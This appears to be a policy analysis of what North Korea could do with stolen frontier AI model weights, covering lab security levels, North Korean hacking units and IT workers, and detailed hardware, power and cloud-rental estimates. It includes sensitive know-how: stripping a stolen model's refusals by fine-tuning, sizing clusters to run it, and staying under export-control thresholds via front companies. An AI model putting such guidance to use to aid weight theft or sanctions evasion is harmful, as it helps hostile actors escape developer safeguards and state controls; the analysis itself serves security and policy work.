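# What North Korea could do with stolen frontier AI model weights

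## Model weights, and why North Korea might steal them

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in a large set of files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model. Engineers call this inference, and they do it on accelerators, which are chips (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the model's arithmetic quickly. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Four tokens make about three English words.

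Training is the expensive part of producing a frontier model, and anyone who copies the weights gets the result without paying for it. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

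A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps secret. Customers send requests to the developer's service and receive answers, but never receive the model itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their best models this way. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. North Korea can get any of these for free, so stealing a closed model only makes sense if it offers something more. One advantage is that closed models are more capable on average, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the gap is widest for frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability of their time.

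Unlike a paid account, a stolen copy is also outside the developer's control. As safeguards against misuse, developers train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check who is behind an account so that they can ban abusers. The filters and account checks run on the developer's computers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The refusals are part of the weights, but a thief can weaken or remove them by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of data. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could strip the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version at scale.

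Distillation is different from stealing weights, though people often mention the two together. It means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which requires one or more accounts with access to the stronger model. The result is an imitation, whereas someone who steals the weights has the original model.

### What a thief would still lack

RAND listed only two other things that someone with stolen weights would need to abuse the model, and thought neither was much of an obstacle. The first was the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, which is a small piece of information that many employees know and that a skilled engineer might work out from the weights. The second was computing power for inference, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or under $7 for a million words.

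That estimate is for a thief who can rent or buy accelerators like any other customer, so it applies poorly to North Korea. The country could easily store the weights, since RAND put frontier models in the terabytes, which a few ordinary disks can hold. But running a model of that size requires loading it into the fast memory of many accelerators at once, and sanctions and export controls restrict North Korea's access to those chips.

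The thief would also lack the serving software, which spreads a large model across many chips and shares its time among many requests. Free serving software exists for open-weight models, but adapting it to an unfamiliar closed model takes experienced engineers. The thief would not have the developer's engineers, or its tools for turning the model into an agent that can carry out a task of many steps on its own. The stolen model could still be useful, but the thief would start with slower and clumsier service than the developer's paying customers get.

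A thief also would not receive later versions. The developer keeps training new models while the stolen copy stays the same, so the copy's advantage shrinks with each better model released, including open-weight ones. A thief could fine-tune the copy for particular jobs, but would have to steal again to keep up with the frontier.

### Which attackers the laboratories could withstand

RAND's study is more than two years old and partly of historical interest, but its ranking of attackers is still useful. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted hacking operations into five categories by resources and skill. They also described five matching levels of security, each of which should stop attackers in its own category and below.

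| Level | Attackers that a system at this level should mostly stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers' untargeted attacks |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees and other insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | The few top-priority operations of the world's most capable states |

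RAND concluded that in 2024 no laboratory could reach level 5, the top of its scale of defences, although it did not grade laboratories individually. Reaching that level would probably take help from national security agencies. The researchers did not think that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The experts agreed closely about the two lowest levels and much less about the highest. Some thought the level 3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

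RAND defined its categories by capacity, not by country, so North Korea's place in them has to be inferred. The study mentions North Korea only once, citing alleged spending of $400 million to $800 million a year, alongside figures for the United States and China, as a sign of how heavily states invest in hacking. The North Korean figure goes back to a 2015 BBC report on a defector's account, so it deserves little weight. The security company NCC Group judged some years ago that Lazarus, the best-known North Korean group, was less skilled than many other state-backed groups. It found that the best teams were highly skilled and others much less so. North Korea's best teams most likely belong in the fourth category and its weaker ones in the third. The fifth seems out of its usual reach, although the country might come closer if it put its best people on a single target.

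RAND put insiders in the third category and warned that they are among the biggest risks to a laboratory that has only reached level 2. A state that can get its own people hired can therefore be dangerous without fourth-category hackers, and North Korea has thousands of people applying for jobs.

Since 2024, developers' public security commitments have improved more than their prospects of stopping the strongest attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some developers now commit to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to RAND's level 3, while others have made no public commitment. It also cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still counted protection against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.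 If North Korea does belong mostly in the fourth category, it is just above the level of attacker that the more careful developers have publicly promised to stop. Developers' actual security may be stronger or weaker than their promises suggest, and they have good reasons not to publish the details.

### The record of thefts so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have come to light between then and early December 2026. Hackers have broken into AI companies in other ways, such as the intrusion into Microsoft's email systems that the report cites.

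RAND, however, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the time leaked permanently: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases the developer had given the weights to selected outsiders, and somebody passed them on. The leaks are therefore little evidence of how hard it is to break into a laboratory, but they show that nobody can recall weights once they have spread.

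The lack of any known theft does not show with any confidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most long-running intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. A thief who wanted to use a model quietly would also have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the victim might prefer not to disclose it.

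### North Korea's hacking organisations

Most of North Korea's hackers work for its military intelligence agency, long known as the Reconnaissance General Bureau. In 2009, as Kim Jong Un prepared to take power, Kim Jong Il's government created the bureau by merging military reconnaissance with the ruling party's overseas intelligence offices. The state renamed it the General Reconnaissance and Information Bureau in 2026. *Beyond Lazarus* (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, 2026), a study by the security companies Kudelski Security and Sekoia, reports that the bureau answers directly to Kim Jong Un and commands the country's most capable hacking units. In July 2026 the party's central military commission called for a broad expansion of the bureau's functions, according to state media cited in the Times of Suriname article *North Korea vows boost to nuclear buildup, military intelligence*.

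The secret police also have hackers. Their ministry became the National Intelligence Agency in 2026. 38 North's *Internal Security and IC Changes* (2026) says the new name probably signals a larger role in foreign intelligence, but could be cosmetic.

Outside analysts name the hacking groups and sort intrusions by their targets, tools and habits, so the groupings can change. MITRE's *Lazarus Group*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hackers, attributes Lazarus to the Reconnaissance General Bureau and traces its activity to at least 2009, but says that North Korean units often reorganise and share staff and tools. Clifford and colleagues now divide Lazarus into six groups, two of which, CryptoCore and Jade Sleet, work only for money. Among the groups outside Lazarus, Kimsuky concentrates on espionage, Andariel combines spying with ransomware, and Reaper, which belongs to the secret police,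 watches defectors and activists in South Korea.

Nearly all of these teams steal money as well as secrets, some of them probably to pay for their own operations. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reported that the FBI blames North Korea for stealing more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2026. The teams have repeatedly broken into well-funded technology companies, and model weights are the kind of valuable digital file they already look for. It is less clear whether they could get past defences built around the weights themselves, since a cryptocurrency exchange and a frontier laboratory protect different things.

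A newer body has a more direct interest in AI. Daily NK's *N. Korea ramps up cyber offensive* (2025) reported that Kim Jong Un had ordered the Reconnaissance General Bureau to set up "Research Center 227" in Pyongyang in early 2025. Its research was to include ways to defeat network security, steal information with AI, hack financial assets, and collect and analyse information automatically. The bureau planned to start with about 90 graduates in software development, automation and information security, who would build tools for North Korean hackers abroad rather than carry out attacks themselves.

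All of this comes from one unnamed source inside North Korea. According to CyberScoop, the security company DTEX has also described the centre, calling it an AI-driven cyber warfare unit, but DTEX's account may not be independent of the first. If the centre exists as described, it would be well suited to using a stolen model. Ninety good programmers could probably get one running on suitable machines, and the centre's reported tasks are ones a strong model does well. Neither account mentions stolen weights or the hardware to run them.

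### IT workers at AI companies

The other arm of the programme consists of North Koreans who take remote technology jobs under false identities and send their pay to the state. Clifford and colleagues estimate that there are thousands of them, working from North Korea and countries such as China, Russia and Laos. Charles Carmakal, chief technology officer of Mandiant Consulting, told a security conference in 2025 that North Koreans had tried to get hired at every Fortune 500 company and that hundreds had found remote work, CyberScoop reported.

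Some of these workers want jobs in AI. Barnhart, an investigator who tracks them, describes one case in 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains*, published in February 2026. The worker had built a relationship with a real recruiter in Florida, who arranged an interview with an organisation focused on AI. During the interview, the worker copied the live subtitles into a language model and used its replies to answer technical questions. The interview seemed to go well. That same day, about 20 other companies showed interest in the worker for AI development roles.

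Barnhart adds that most IT workers just earn money, but that the state authorises some to steal their employers' intellectual property, and that some actively seek jobs at AI companies. These jobs give them training and access to private technology, which North Korea can then use at home. Workers without this authorisation also look around. In the cases that Clifford and colleagues examined, workers searched the internal documents of their employers and of client companies where they worked as consultants. They also often shared internet connections with the hacking teams, so what a worker finds can plausibly reach people who know how to exploit it.

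This is the closest thing to public evidence of North Korean interest in AI companies' secrets, and it is weak. The interview comes from Barnhart's unpublished notes of March 2025. The employers are unnamed, and there may not have been a frontier developer among them. AI jobs also pay well, which would be reason enough to apply for a worker who has to bring in foreign currency. Barnhart does not mention weights. Even an applicant hired by a careful laboratory would still be far from obtaining the weights. At RAND's third security level, only a limited number of authorised staff can work with them, and they do so through software that makes copying difficult.

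## The hardware a stolen model needs, and what North Korea has

Running a large model takes enough memory to hold it, chips fast enough to make it useful, and electricity. Outsiders don't know the exact requirements of a closed model because developers keep its size secret, but they can estimate them reasonably well from large open-weight models. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Mistral's Large 4, released in October 2026, is about the same size. K2 is no longer among the best models, but it is a convenient stand-in because Moonshot published its design in detail.

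The memory, speed and power figures below are calculated from K2's design and chip makers' specifications, not measured. A stolen model could be several times larger than K2. One with five trillion parameters would need five times as much memory for its weights.

### Memory

The memory that a model's weights fill equals the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. At one byte each, a trillion parameters fill 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 13 of them, or 125 gaming cards with 8 gigabytes each. Newer accelerators hold more, and a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200s has 1,128 gigabytes.

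| Bytes per parameter | Memory for a trillion parameters | Accelerators of 80 GB | Gaming cards of 8 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 250 |
| 1 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 125 |
| ½ | 500 GB | 7 | 63 |
| ¼ | 250 GB | 4 | 32 |

Engineers move a model down this table by compressing it, which here means rounding each parameter more coarsely. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers commonly serve models at half or even a quarter of their original size. A model that started at two bytes per parameter would then take one byte or half a byte. Compression also speeds the model up, since the chips have less data to read.

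Compression makes a model less accurate, and the loss grows steeply at the bottom of the table. When Brown and colleagues compressed a small model of 1.5 billion parameters with a standard method, its performance fell sharply below about two bits (a quarter of a byte) per parameter. Their method shrinks weights much further, but the user has to expand them before running the model, so it doesn't reduce the hardware needed. Even small losses could matter for agents, because errors accumulate over a long task. If compression added a 1% chance at each step of a mistake that ruins the task, an agent's chance of completing 100 steps would fall by nearly two-thirds.

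The model also needs memory for each conversation it is running. It stores numbers for every token it has read or written, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. K2 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, so an agent with 100,000 tokens of instructions, files and notes takes up about 7 gigabytes. Meta's Llama 3.1, an older model with a less memory-efficient design, would need about 52 gigabytes for the same text.

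In practice, a thief would therefore want more than the minimum of 13 accelerators. Sixteen H100s, in two servers of eight, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Loading K2's weights at one byte per parameter leaves 280 gigabytes, enough for 40 agents of this kind, or for five with Llama's design. The serving software also needs some memory, so the real numbers would be a little lower.

### Speed, and why many small cards are a poor substitute

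A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the parameters involved from memory. This reading usually limits the speed more than the arithmetic does. K2 is a "mixture of experts", a design that divides most of the model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. K2 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token, or 32 gigabytes at one byte each. All the parameters still have to be in memory, since the next token may use different ones.

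An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second from its memory. With 40 agents running at once, producing the next token for all of them requires reading more than half of the model's parts. Sixteen H100s could do this about 60 times a second, which limits each agent to about 60 tokens a second. Delays in the software and in the links between chips would reduce this, perhaps to 20. At that speed, the 40 agents would write about 70 million tokens a day, or some 50 million words.

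More agents could share the machine only if each kept less text in memory or waited its turn. Agents spend some time waiting for other programs to finish, so a well-run system could serve more than 40 in rotation, but the total would still be in the dozens or perhaps the low hundreds.

Gaming cards are less useful for running a large model than their specifications suggest. Nvidia's RTX 2070, released in 2018, has 8 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 448 gigabytes a second. Matching the memory of the sixteen H100s would take 160 of these cards, and their combined reading speed would be about a third higher than that of the H100s. But each card can hold only a small piece of the model, so the cards have to pass their results to one another.

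There are two main ways to divide the work. In the first, each card holds one piece of the model and finishes its part before the next card begins. This sends little data over the links, but only one card at a time works on any conversation. Even with instant links, each agent would get at most about 11 tokens a second, and with 40 agents running, around three-quarters of the cards would be idle at any moment. In the second, many cards work on the same part of the model simultaneously and have to combine their results more than 120 times for every token. Each chip in an H100 server can send about 450 gigabytes a second to the others, while an ordinary ten-gigabit office network carries just over 1 gigabyte a second between machines. Each exchange also involves a delay. If it were a thousandth of a second, the delays alone would add about an eighth of a second per token.

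In practice, a cluster like this might generate a few tokens per second for each agent. It would fill about 40 computers and draw about 34 kilowatts, compared with roughly 20 for the two H100 servers. The cards also lack some of the number formats that newer models use, so engineers would have to convert the weights. If the old cards lasted two years on average, one of the 160 would fail every four or five days, and each failure would stop the model until someone replaced the card or redistributed the model across the remaining ones.

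A simpler way to run a model slowly is to keep the weights in a server's ordinary memory and do the computation on its main processor. A current server processor can read its memory at around 460 gigabytes a second, which limits a model built like K2 to about 14 tokens a second for one conversation, and perhaps half that in practice. Reading the input is a bigger problem, because processors do arithmetic much more slowly than accelerators. An input of 100,000 tokens could take anywhere from several minutes to half an hour. One patient user could get answers this way, but it would be a bad way to run agents that read a lot of code. The output speed also depends on the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. A model that used all its trillion parameters for every token would produce about one token every two seconds at best.

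### From one server to tens of thousands of accelerators

What North Korea could do at home depends on which of three quantities of hardware it can gather.

| Hardware | Power, before cooling | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| One or two servers (8 to 16 accelerators) | 10 to 20 kW | Private use by a small team, dozens of agents, light fine-tuning |
| Some hundreds of accelerators (here 512) | About 650 kW | More than a thousand agents, or full fine-tuning |
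| Tens of thousands (here 20,000) | About 25 MW | Training a successor |

One or two servers would be enough for private use. Research Center 227, the reported hacking-research unit, was to start with about 90 staff, so 40 agents would give it roughly one for every two people. That would be useful to a team writing software, and the model's developer would not see any of the use. The same servers could also handle light fine-tuning, in which engineers train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged. The thief could probably weaken the model's refusals this way.

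With 512 H100s, North Korea could run 32 copies of the model, each on 16 accelerators, for a total of about 1,280 agents, which begins to be enough for whole organisations. Alternatively, it could fine-tune the entire model, which takes far more memory than running it. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, the correction to it, and a record of past corrections. For a trillion parameters that comes to 16,000 gigabytes, or 200 H100s, not counting memory for the training text. Full fine-tuning can teach a model more than an add-on can, such as detailed knowledge of a specialised field, if North Korea has good data on it.

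Training a successor might take 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a plausible figure for a recent frontier model. An H100 can do up to about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve about 40% of that maximum. At that rate, 20,000 accelerators would need nearly five months and 512 would need more than 15 years. The smaller cluster could train a model like K2 in about half a year, but there would be little point because North Korea can download K2 for free. Training a successor would also require the training data, the recipe and many failed experiments, none of which come with stolen weights.

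### The chips in North Korean research papers

The best-known evidence on North Korea's hardware comes from the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean state research institute. Its researchers read North Korean scientific papers to find out what equipment the authors used. They published reports on 30 November 2025 and in June 2026.

According to Particle.news' *South Korean Report*, the first covered work at the Academy of Sciences' Mathematics Research Institute and at a university. The North Korean researchers were working on face recognition, tracking several moving objects at once, speech synthesis and accent identification, and had used graphics cards that US sanctions prohibit. MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025) adds that North Koreans have been designing lightweight algorithms for settings with little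 power or data since the late 1990s.

Press accounts, such as Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto*, name the graphics card as the "GeForce RTX 2700". Nvidia does not appear to have sold any card of that name. Somebody most likely swapped two digits of RTX 2070, the 8-gigabyte gaming card in the calculation above. That is a guess, but it fits a June 2026 summary by the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), which said INSS had found that most of the hardware dated from 2016 to 2018 or was second-hand equipment smuggled into the country. NK News' *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities* (2026) also describes older Nvidia cards, along with chips from Qualcomm. Qualcomm is best known for phone chips, which would not help run a model with a trillion parameters.

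If the card was an RTX 2070, it could hold less than 1% of the stand-in model. The RTX 2070 was a consumer gaming card on sale in 2019, and a face-recognition experiment needs only one. The headlines about "banned Nvidia GPUs" therefore make the finding sound more alarming than it is.

INSS's method also relies on published papers, which hacking units mostly don't write. Yoon (2025), in *North Korea’s National Cyber–AI Strategy under Kim Jong-un*, notes that the state develops military and security technology in secret, so published North Korean AI research is probably at a different level. Papers also appear some time after the experiments. The INSS reports are therefore good evidence that ordinary laboratories have old and modest equipment, but weak evidence about the best machine in the country, which is the one that would matter for a stolen model.

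### Smuggled accelerators

Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) suggests that state agencies are getting better hardware. It cites a source in China who said that North Korean trading companies there had been shipping computers and parts into North Korea since the start of January 2026, including processors, memory and graphics cards. Some of the computers were for sale to individuals, but a substantial share were high-performance machines for state organisations. The agencies ordering the most advanced GPUs were generally those in charge of hacking teams or military research.

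UN sanctions prohibit this trade, and Chinese customs will not clear the goods, so the companies smuggle them across the border from Liaoning and Jilin provinces. Daily NK reports that cutting-edge GPUs cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that the price did not deter some agencies. Data-centre accelerators cost that much, while even the best gaming cards normally cost a few thousand. If the agencies paid such prices, they were buying the sort of chip that a stolen model needs.

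But all this depends on a single unnamed source, and the article gives no quantities or hardware models, so it is consistent with either four accelerators or four hundred. A border trader and an AI engineer may also mean different things by "top of the line".

*Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) reported in late November that racks of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, which US rules bar from China, had turned up in a data centre there. Nvidia's largest standard Blackwell rack has 72 accelerators and over 13,000 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a dozen copies of the stand-in model's weights. It also draws around 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so it would be hard to install in secret. The report does not concern North Korea, but it suggests that smugglers can already get complete systems past US controls and into China, which would leave a North Korean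 buyer with only the shorter trip across the Chinese border.

North Korea could probably afford the hardware but would have a harder time finding sellers, because Chinese companies want the same chips and a sale to North Korea carries extra risk for everyone involved. At an assumed $30,000 each, 512 accelerators would cost about $15 million. Constantin reported that the FBI blames North Korea for stealing more than $6 billion from Binance in 2026. The 64 H100-type servers needed to hold those accelerators would weigh about eight tonnes and fit on a lorry. Reaching 20,000 accelerators would take 2,500 such servers. Buying that many without anyone noticing seems close to impossible, and even legitimate companies have trouble getting them.

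North Korea can't make the chips itself. The Moscow Times reported in July 2025, citing NK News, that South Korean authorities had seen only three semiconductor plants operating in the country. The count doesn't show what the plants produce, but Yoon writes that even the newest North Korean phones lag behind the rest of the world and use Chinese parts. Accelerators also require some of the most demanding mass production in the world. In its November 2026 review of the North Korean economy, the Korea Development Institute, a South Korean state think tank, found that the machine industry still has a gap between building individual pieces of equipment and mass production (KDI 2026).

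Russia would be a poor alternative supplier. A former South Korean diplomat who had served in Moscow told NK News that Russia cannot make high-performance AI chips and relies heavily on imports, according to The Moscow Times. Russia could still pass some imported chips on to North Korea, but that would leave fewer for its own users.

### Electricity

North Korea generated 4.2% as much electricity as South Korea in 2024, according to Khang Vu's essay *North Korea’s Risky Bet on Military AI* (The Diplomat, 2026). Vu, a political scientist, concludes that this much electricity is not enough to power data centres for AI training.

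North Korea probably generates enough electricity to run a stolen model. South Korea generates roughly 600 terawatt-hours a year and the North about 4% as much, which is about 25 terawatt-hours, or an average of nearly 3,000 megawatts. Two H100 servers need 0.02 megawatts, which a small diesel generator can supply. A cluster of 512 accelerators would need less than 1 megawatt, including cooling. A cluster of 20,000 would need around 35 megawatts, a little over 1% of the country's average output. Diverting that much power would worsen the country's chronic shortages, but a government that pays for nuclear weapons could choose to accept that.

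Unreliable electricity is a more serious problem than the total supply. A training run uses thousands of chips for months, and frequent power cuts would force it to stop and restart repeatedly from saved copies. KDI used satellite images to map the main hydropower plants and found limits on how they operate. River flow also changes with the seasons. Backup power can cover a server room cheaply, but covering 35 megawatts would take roughly a small power station. Electricity is therefore an obstacle to training a successor but almost irrelevant to running one stolen copy.

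A large site would also be easier to find than one or two servers, which could be kept in a locked room. Tens of megawatts of computing need power lines, transformers and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph.

### What North Korean researchers know how to do

Running a large model takes skilled people as well as chips. North Korea has been doing AI research since the 1990s. Hyuk Kim (2024), in *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, traces projects from a 1998 program called Eunbyul to work on forecasting air pollution and monitoring vibration in hydroelectric turbines. Kim thought sanctions might block hardware purchases but that AI was hard to contain this way, because software and knowledge can move without physical shipment. He also warned that cloud computing could let North Koreans use chips abroad.

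Yoon examined the January 2025 issues of three North Korean computing journals and listed 19 papers on AI and computer networks. The papers use established neural networks such as YOLO, which finds objects in pictures, and U-Net, which divides an image into regions. They apply them to heart scans, dust forecasts, Korean speech recognition and similar tasks. Most of these methods date from the mid-2010s or earlier, and an experiment with them usually runs on one graphics card. None of the titles mentions a large language model. The papers are one or two pages long, so Yoon cautions that they are a poor basis for judging quality.

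This literature shows that North Korean researchers can read foreign research and adapt it to local needs. It contains no evidence that they have run a model across many accelerators, which is a separate skill. They could learn it from open-weight models and free serving software if they had machines to practise on. Barnhart's study for 38 North suggests they would take that route. He says North Korean operators usually prefer the easiest path over original development, for example by reusing open-source projects with few changes. He also reports that the state is placing new AI units such as Research Center 227 near the universities that already train its programmers, including Kim Chaek University of Technology and Kim Il Sung University.

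Foreign help is harder to get, but still possible. A UN resolution of November 2016 prohibits scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea, as 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) notes. In a 2025 interview reported by The Moscow Times, Kim Kwang Hyok, who directs the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University, acknowledged that sanctions were a significant obstacle and said that North Korea was sending students, interns and researchers to Russia and other countries.

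Official support seems to be growing. Yoon found that planned science spending rose by 9.5% in 2024 and 9.0% in 2025, while the total budget rose by 3.4% and 3.8%. The government publishes only percentages, so outsiders cannot tell how much money this is or how much goes to AI. Yoon still sees three structural limits: weak hardware, the power shortage, and too little data, because most people can use only a closed national network.

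Stolen weights would remove much of the data problem, since the developer has already trained the model on enormous amounts of text. They would also spare North Korea the computing needed for training, but running the model would still take far more hardware than the INSS reports describe.

### What North Korea could probably run at home

North Korea could very likely run a slow copy of a stolen model. A server with a terabyte or more of ordinary memory could run a model of K2's size and design for one or two users, and if Daily NK's source is right, North Korea already smuggles in the main components of servers. Such a server would be enough to test the weights, show officials that the theft had worked, and answer occasional difficult questions, but not to run many agents.

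North Korea could probably also get one or two proper accelerator servers, though no public evidence shows that it has any. They would cost perhaps half a million to a million dollars, fit in a van and run off a generator, and the agencies that would want them are the ones Daily NK names as buyers. A frontier model much larger than a trillion parameters would need more hardware, possibly a whole Blackwell rack or several older servers.

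North Korea could have hundreds of accelerators at home, but there is no evidence that it does. It would have the money and electricity for them. It is less clear whether smugglers could find that many chips and whether North Korean engineers could keep them working without the manufacturer's help. It would be surprising if North Korea already had a cluster of this size, but less surprising if it could build one over a year or two of determined buying.

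Tens of thousands of AI chips are out of North Korea's reach for the foreseeable future, so it could use and adapt a stolen frontier model but could not train the next one at home. Its copy would serve only dozens of agents, while thousands of the state's hackers and IT workers might want to use it. That gives Pyongyang a strong reason to look for computers abroad.

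## Running the model on computers in other countries

North Korea could get computing power abroad by renting servers through a front company, running its own machines in a country where its teams already live, borrowing a foreign partner's machines, or breaking into someone else's cloud account. In each case, the host country's police can enter the building where the computers are. No public evidence shows North Korea running a stolen model in any of these ways, so the entries in the table are estimates.

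| Route | Cost | How large it could grow | Who could notice | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through a front company | About $210,000 a year for eight accelerators | Hundreds of servers | The provider, the intermediary, their banks | The provider, the host state |
| Machines run by North Korean teams | $500,000 to $1 million for two servers, plus electricity | A few servers at each site | Landlords, network operators, local police | The host state |
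| A willing partner | Whatever the partner asks | From one server to thousands | The partner's staff, intelligence services | The partner, the host state |
| Hijacked accounts | Almost nothing | Possibly hundreds of servers, for hours or days | The account's owner, the provider | The account's owner, the provider |

### Renting through a front company

Cloud providers rent out servers by the hour, and customers use them over the internet. At an assumed $3 an hour for each H100, which is within the range of recent years, a server with eight of them costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. Buying the eight chips at $30,000 each would cost $240,000, so renting for a year saves little money. The main advantage of renting is that North Korea would not have to smuggle in the chips.

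North Korea could rent about 285 of these servers for a year with $60 million, about one per cent of the more than $6 billion stolen from Binance. With two servers for each copy of a trillion-parameter model and 40 agents on each copy, it could run about 5,700 agents, compared with dozens on the one or two servers it could probably get at home. For the same money, it could rent about 430 servers at $2 an hour or about 140 at $6. Even at the higher price, money would not be the main obstacle, although North Korea would first have to turn stolen cryptocurrency into payments that a provider accepts.

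In 2024, Hyuk Kim warned that North Korean researchers might take a foreign model built for civilian purposes and fine-tune it for military ones, using the advanced Nvidia chips available through cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure. He urged governments to talk to cloud providers about screening new customers more carefully. In its coverage of the warning, DatacenterDynamics added that North Korea could use shell companies to reach these services, as it has done to evade other sanctions. Kim did not name any provider that had rented to North Korea.

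Providers know who their customers say they are, how they pay and how much data they move. They don't usually inspect what a customer runs, and a stolen model would look much like any other large language model. So a front company with a clean bank account could probably rent a few servers. If it ordered hundreds, the provider would question it much more closely about its business and owners.

Intermediaries have nevertheless supplied Chinese companies with large amounts of computing capacity. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology giants. Those customers had real businesses and good reasons to want so many chips, both of which a North Korean front company would have to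 invent. The Megaspeed case is therefore good evidence that a lot of capacity is for rent, but weaker evidence that North Korea could get much of it.

### The American rule on remote access to chips

Until November 2026, US export controls covered the shipment of chips but not their use over the internet. The law firm Wiley's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers the controls. US sanctions already barred Americans from selling services to North Korea, but a foreign provider using American chips was less restricted.

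A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows the gap. In its official statement, BIS (2026) mentions only stopping customers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, but *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the rule as a move to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad. The rule also covers North Korea, because it applies to Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes.

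Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Capacity is counted across linked data centres as well as at a single one.

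That threshold is high for North Korea's purposes. In explaining an earlier rule, the law firm Perkins Coie equated 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end accelerators. At that ratio, 12 million units is about 760 accelerators, or 95 servers. On the assumptions above, 95 servers would run about 1,900 agents and cost $20 million a year. Newer chips score higher, so fewer of them would reach the limit, but a useful North Korean operation could still stay well below it.

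The rule also depends on someone knowing where the customer has its headquarters. North Korean front companies exist to hide this, which a large Chinese company can't easily do. The rule might still catch a front company by accident, since providers now have more reason to ask who owns their customers. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on.

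A US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 sets terms for exporting some advanced chips to China. Applicants must list any remote users in North Korea, Russia and several other countries, and the Chinese buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. American officials would struggle to check that screening inside a Chinese data centre.

### Machines run by North Korean teams abroad

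North Korea could also place the machines with its IT workers abroad. The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025) reports that the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found these workers in at least eight countries. Most were in China, and the others were in Russia, Laos, Cambodia, Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Nigeria and Tanzania. Eleven governments, including those of the United States, South Korea and Japan, use the team to track violations of UN sanctions. Its findings draw on the members' own information and open sources, and neither China nor Russia is a member.

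These teams have housing, internet connections and ways to move money, all of which a small server site would need. In October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned Kim Ki Hyok, accusing him of leading a group of IT workers in Russia and making sure they met their earnings targets (Greig, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, 2026). The teams can also move between countries. An annex to the 2025 report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team lists members of one delegation who relocated from Laos to China.

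Two H100 servers would use about 175,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year before cooling, costing about $17,500 at an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour. They would produce too much heat and noise and draw too much power for an ordinary flat, but a small workshop could hold them. In China, the team could buy chips on the local grey market and avoid smuggling them across the North Korean border. To expand, the team would need either a larger site, which would look more like a data centre, or several small ones, each of which could be discovered.

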